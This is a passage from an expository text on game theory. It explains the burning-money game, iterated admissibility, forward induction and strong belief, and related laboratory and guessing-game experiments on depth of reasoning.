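| **Burn, D** | −1, 0 | 0, 3 | −1, 0 | 0, 3 |

Iterated admissibility takes five rounds:

1. Burning and then playing D yields at most 0. If Ann keeps the money and plays U with probability 1/4 and D with probability 3/4, she expects 0.75 whatever Bob does. "Burn, D" is therefore dominated.
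2. Ann now plays U whenever she burns, so Bob should answer burning with L. LL weakly dominates LR, and RL weakly dominates RR.
3. Burning and playing U now guarantees Ann 2. "Keep, D" yields at most 1, so it goes.
4. Ann now plays U whether or not she burns, so LL weakly dominates RL.
5. Bob plays L in either case. Ann gets 3 if she keeps the money and 2 if she burns it, so she keeps it.

The outcome is 3 for Ann and 1 for Bob. In a complete type structure, fourth-order assumption of rationality is enough to reach it. The outcome would be the same if Ann could burn any other fixed amount from 1/4 to 2, inclusive. If the amount were less than 1/4, "Burn, D" would survive the first round, and if it were more than 2, "Keep, D" would survive the third.

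In some games no single amount of burned money works. Suppose both players get 90 at (U, L), 72 at (D, R) and nothing otherwise. Ann can guarantee herself an expected 40 by mixing, so burning money and then playing D is dominated only if she burns at least 32. But after burning 32 she can get at most 58, which is no reason to give up the 72 she might get by keeping the money and playing D.

Ben-Porath and Dekel solve this by letting Ann choose among many amounts to burn, such as any multiple of 10. Burning 40 and playing D yields at most 32, so if Bob sees her burn 40, he expects U and plays L, which guarantees her 50. Burning 30 and playing D yields at most 42, so it is now dominated, and burning 30 guarantees her 60. By the same reasoning, burning 20 guarantees 70 and burning 10 guarantees 80. Burning nothing and playing D yields at most 72, so Ann plays U if she burns nothing, and she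 gets 90.

They prove that this works in every finite two-player game in which Ann has a unique best outcome and Bob would lose by deviating from it, provided the steps are smaller than the gap between her best and next-best payoffs.

### Forward induction and strong belief

The rounds correspond to forward induction, a term Kohlberg and Mertens coined for reasoning that treats unexpected moves as deliberate. If Ann burns 1, Bob can infer that she intends to play U, since she could have expected more by keeping the money than by burning it and playing D. If she keeps the money, he can infer that she expects more than the 2 that burning would have secured, so again she intends to play U. Bob could also use forward induction in the outside-option game to interpret Ann's refusal of a guaranteed 2.

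Robert Stalnaker (1998) and, independently, Battigalli and Siniscalchi in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (2002) made this idea precise. In a game where players observe earlier moves, each player has a belief at every point the game might reach, including points they did not expect. A player strongly believes an event if they give it probability 1 at the start and at every later point where the observed moves are still compatible with it. For example, Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational if he starts with this belief and abandons it only after a move she could not have made if she were rational.

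Rationality and common strong belief in rationality is defined like RCAR, with strong belief in place of assumption. Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that, in a complete type structure, the strategies consistent with it are exactly those that survive extensive-form rationalizability, a procedure Pearce proposed in 1984. A strategy survives a round if it is optimal at every point it can reach, given suitable beliefs. Wherever the observed moves allow, these beliefs must give probability 1 to opposing strategies that survived the previous round.

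In the burning-money game, the procedure removes the same strategies in the same order as iterated admissibility. It also determines what Bob would think if Ann burned the money after all. He could no longer believe that she had followed every step, but he could still believe that she was rational and expected him to play L if she burned it and R if she didn't. Dekel and Siniscalchi describe this as attributing to the opponent the highest degree of strategic sophistication that fits the observed moves.

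Strong belief closely resembles assumption. Under strong belief, Bob gives an event probability 1 until the moves he observes contradict it. Under assumption, he gives it probability 1 in his first hypotheses, until they have covered the whole event. The main difference is that the moves in the game determine when he gives up a strong belief, whereas his own ordering of hypotheses determines where an assumption ends. Neither notion is monotonic. With finitely many states, a full-support LCPS corresponds to a system of beliefs that covers every possible piece of news. A player assumes an event under the LCPS exactly when they strongly believe it under that system.

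Common strong belief is possible in complete and continuous type structures, but common assumption is not. In their supplement, Brandenburger and colleagues attribute the difference to the news a player must be prepared for. Suppose Ann must strongly believe every event in a shrinking sequence. She can do so exactly when each possible piece of news either is compatible with all the events holding together or rules out every event from some point on.

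In Battigalli and Siniscalchi's setting, a move in the game that is consistent with each event in the sequence is also consistent with all of them together, because the type sets are compact and the relevant events are closed. Assumption, however, requires Ann to be prepared for every open event. In a complete and continuous structure, some open events overlap each event in the sequence but contain no point that belongs to them all.

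### Where the two solutions agree and part

When players move in turn, see every move and have no coincidental ties in their payoffs, common strong belief and iterated admissibility both lead to the backward induction outcome. Dekel and Siniscalchi derive this for common strong belief from a 1997 theorem by Battigalli. For iterated admissibility, it follows from Marx and Swinkels's result on the order of removal, because backward induction amounts to removing weakly dominated strategies in one particular order.

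Common strong belief need not lead to the backward induction strategies, though. In an example by Philip Reny, Ann does better to stop at once than to continue and then stop. If she continues, Bob must therefore conclude that she will continue again, so he continues too, whereas under backward induction he would stop. Ann stops at her first move under either theory, so nobody observes the difference.

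The solutions differ when moves are simultaneous. Bob then has nothing to observe, so strong belief is just probability-1 belief, and common strong belief leads only to the repeated removal of strictly dominated strategies. In Samuelson's game without a consistent pair, common strong belief rules out no strategies, while iterated admissibility selects (T, L).

Iterated admissibility and strong belief in rationality can also give different results when payoffs happen to tie. If the amount Ann can burn is exactly 1/4, burning and playing D yields at most 0.75, which is also what the mixture guarantees her if she keeps the money. Iterated admissibility still removes "Burn, D", because the mixture weakly dominates it. But "Burn, D" is a best reply if Ann is certain that Bob will respond to burning with R and thinks he will play L with probability 1/4 if she keeps the money. Strong belief in her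 rationality therefore does not rule out "Burn, D", so the remaining steps do not follow.

### Can an unused option carry a message?

Many people find it hard to accept that Ann can communicate something by not burning money. Ariel Rubinstein objected that people do not see burning money as relevant to the game. Almost anyone could tear up a banknote before a negotiation, but if an analyst includes this option for only one player, whether Ann or Bob, iterated admissibility gives that player the advantage.

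Ben-Porath and Dekel accept much of this criticism. They show that the prediction can change when both players can burn money. If the players burn money one after the other in battle of the sexes, the one who burns last gets their favourite outcome. In the game with an outside option, if Bob can burn money after Ann declines the option, her declining no longer signals how she will play, and she takes the option.

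Even players with the same interests can fail to benefit from the option to burn money. In one of Ben-Porath and Dekel's games, both players get 9 if they cooperate and 6 if they both play safe, and they first choose simultaneously whether to burn 1.5 each. Iterated admissibility allows both to burn money and then play safe, which leaves each with 4.5. This can happen if each player thinks cooperation will follow only if they alone burn money.

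They respond to the charge of artificiality by arguing that some real situations already contain costly moves available to only one side. In their example, a worker chooses how much education to get before bargaining with a firm. The worker is worth 1 or 2 to the firm, and education costs the more valuable worker half as much. The firm and the worker then each name a wage, in multiples of 0.1, and the firm hires the worker at the wage the worker asked for if it offered at least that much.

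Many wages are possible in equilibrium, but a test based on forward induction leaves only one outcome. The less valuable worker gets no education and earns 0.9, while the more valuable one gets 1 unit of education and earns 1.9. The worker gets almost all of the surplus because they could have signaled a higher wage demand by getting more education.

This answers Rubinstein when a costly move is an obvious part of the situation and only one player has it. It does not help in ordinary coordination problems, where the analyst has no good reason to model one player's opportunities for waste and leave out the other's.

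### Burning money in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, tested the argument in an experiment. Players burned money in only about 6% of cases. That fits the prediction, but players may have kept their money simply because they saw no reason to burn it.

In the experiment, the player with the option to burn money gained an advantage when participants moved in sequence, but not when they saw the same game as one large payoff table. First movers in a control treatment gained a similar advantage by choosing between two identical games, even though that choice could not signal anything. Going first seems to have drawn attention to the first mover's preferred outcome.

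A later experiment in Wrocław, with 96 students, was designed to make the reasoning easier. The players chose between a large and a small set of figures on a screen, after practice rounds without burning. In one version, if the first mover chose the large set and the second player chose the small one, the first mover got 6 points and the second player got 5. In the opposite case, they got 4 and 7. If both chose the large set, each got 3, and if both chose the small set, the first mover got 3 and the second player got 1. The first mover could begin by giving up 1 point. Iterated admissibility predicts that first movers keep the point and get 6.

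First movers burned the point in 37.5% of rounds. After burning, they were more likely to choose the large set, and second movers were more likely to choose the small one. These effects were much weaker in a control treatment where first movers did not know which of two keys would burn the point. Second movers therefore seem to have responded to the intention behind the burning, not just to the lost point.

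Keeping the point was much less effective. First movers who kept it got their favourite outcome in only about 12% of rounds, and second movers got theirs in 50%. In the control treatment the figures were 8% and 61%, so being able to burn deliberately may have helped first movers slightly. But in the practice rounds without the option, second movers got their favourite outcome only 41% of the time. Some second movers may have taken keeping the point as a sign that the first mover would give way, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

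The experimenters also tracked the eyes of 16 participants. Second movers looked at the option the first mover had not chosen in 62.5% of rounds when the choice was deliberate, but in only 14% when it was random. A second mover who thought that only moving first mattered would have no reason to look at that option.

The pattern fits the number of steps each inference takes. Bob needs the first two rounds of removal to answer burning with L, and four to answer keeping with L. Many people appear to manage the shorter inference when the game is easy to understand, and few manage the longer one.

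Some players may follow the argument but doubt that others will. In 2016, Piotr Evdokimov and Aldo Rustichini asked players about their reasoning in a game with an outside option. First movers often understood what they could signal by declining the option, but were not confident that the other player would understand.

Balkenborg and Nagel, in *An Experiment on Forward vs. Backward Induction*, used an outside-option game in which forward induction conflicts with backward induction based on a prominent and relatively safe equilibrium. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory, which selects that equilibrium, fitted the data much better than forward induction did. Balkenborg and Nagel think that concerns about fairness and limits on reasoning both contributed to this result.

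### Guessing games

Guessing games give a more direct measure of how many steps people take. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7. Any number above 66.7 is weakly dominated by 66.7, which wins whenever the higher number would and sometimes when the higher number would not.

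If nobody chooses a number above 66.7, the target cannot exceed 44.4. The next two rounds lower the limit to 29.6 and 19.8, and after k rounds it is 100 × (2/3)ᵏ. The limit takes twelve rounds to fall below 1. If players can choose any real number, no finite number of rounds leaves only 0.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with groups of 15 to 18 students. With a target of two thirds of the average, the mean first choice was about 37 and the median was 33. Nobody chose 0, and about a tenth chose numbers above 67.

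A choice of 33 survives two rounds of removal but not the third. Nagel proposes that people start from 50, the average of random choices, and take a few steps of best reply from there. One step leads to 33 and two lead to 22. A player can therefore choose 33 without reasoning through two rounds of removal or thinking about anyone else's rationality.

In *Iterated Dominance and Iterated Best Response in Experimental "p-Beauty Contests"*, Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998) had 277 participants play ten rounds in groups of three or seven. In some of their games, players chose numbers from 100 to 200 and the target was 1.1 or 1.3 times the average. With 1.3, the first step of removal eliminates all numbers below 130, the second eliminates those below 169, and the third leaves only 200. With 1.1, the same process takes eight steps.

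Players' first choices in these games varied widely, then moved towards the equilibrium as play continued. This movement is weak evidence for higher-order reasoning, because players who only respond to the previous average will also approach the equilibrium.

These experiments test how far people reason and how far they expect others to reason, not the theorems on iterated admissibility, which state what players will do if they meet certain conditions. Someone who chooses 33 presumably does not meet the conditions for the third round of removal, and may also have good reason not to act as if others do. In Nagel's sessions, two thirds of the average was about 25, so 0 would have been a poor choice for someone who predicted the others' choices correctly.

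With only two players, neither needs to predict the other's choice. If they choose a and b, the target is (a + b)/3, and the lower number is always closer to it. Choosing 0 therefore beats any positive number and ties with 0, so it is weakly dominant and one round of removal solves the game.

In *The Two-Person Beauty Contest*, Grosskopf and Nagel (2008) found that only about 10% of 132 students chose 0, compared with about 37% of 130 professionals at economics and psychology conferences. Most participants therefore failed to choose the admissible strategy, even though they did not have to reason about the other player.

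This violates caution, but not necessarily ordinary rationality. A player who is certain that the other will choose at least 50 loses nothing by choosing 33. But so many people were probably not that certain, and more likely did not notice that the lower number always wins. If so, researchers cannot simply count players' orders of belief from how low they choose in larger groups, because many people miss the first step.

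### Limited reasoning or limited expectations of others

Behavioural economists often describe results like Nagel's with level-k models. A level-0 player chooses without thinking strategically, for example at random. A level-1 player chooses a best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, players choose a best reply to a mixture of all lower levels.

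Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, point out that a player's level can have two meanings. Someone who chooses 22 in the guessing game may be unable to reason any further. Or they may be able to reason without limit but expect everyone else to choose 33, which makes 22 their best choice.

Liu and Ziegler separate these explanations by treating a player's level as private information. A level-2 player knows the payoff table for certain but only believes that the other player is at a lower level. The model has two parameters, the player's level k and the number n of steps they take in reasoning about rationality and beliefs. All players in the model can reason without limit, but an analyst can impose a limit by fixing n.

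Liu and Ziegler prove that, in the standard level-k model, players must reason to at least order k to behave as level k predicts. If they reason only to some order n below k, the only restriction on their choices is that they survive n rounds of ordinary rationalizability. An experimenter who estimates the levels in a group may therefore be measuring what participants believe about each other rather than how far they can reason.

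Liu and Ziegler also analyse a weaker theory that keeps only the basic belief restrictions common to level-k models. If the analyst does not know how level-0 players behave, this theory allows even high-level players to choose any strategy that is a best reply to some belief. An experimenter therefore cannot infer someone's level from a choice without also assuming where the reasoning starts, such as at 50 in guessing games.

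Separating ability from expectations is also difficult in practice. In a 2016 model by Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta, players decide how far to reason based on their cognitive abilities and the stakes, and they have separate beliefs about how far others will reason. Later experiments by Alaoui, Katharina Janezic and Penta, and by Ye Jin, found that people's depth of reasoning and their beliefs about others were linked.
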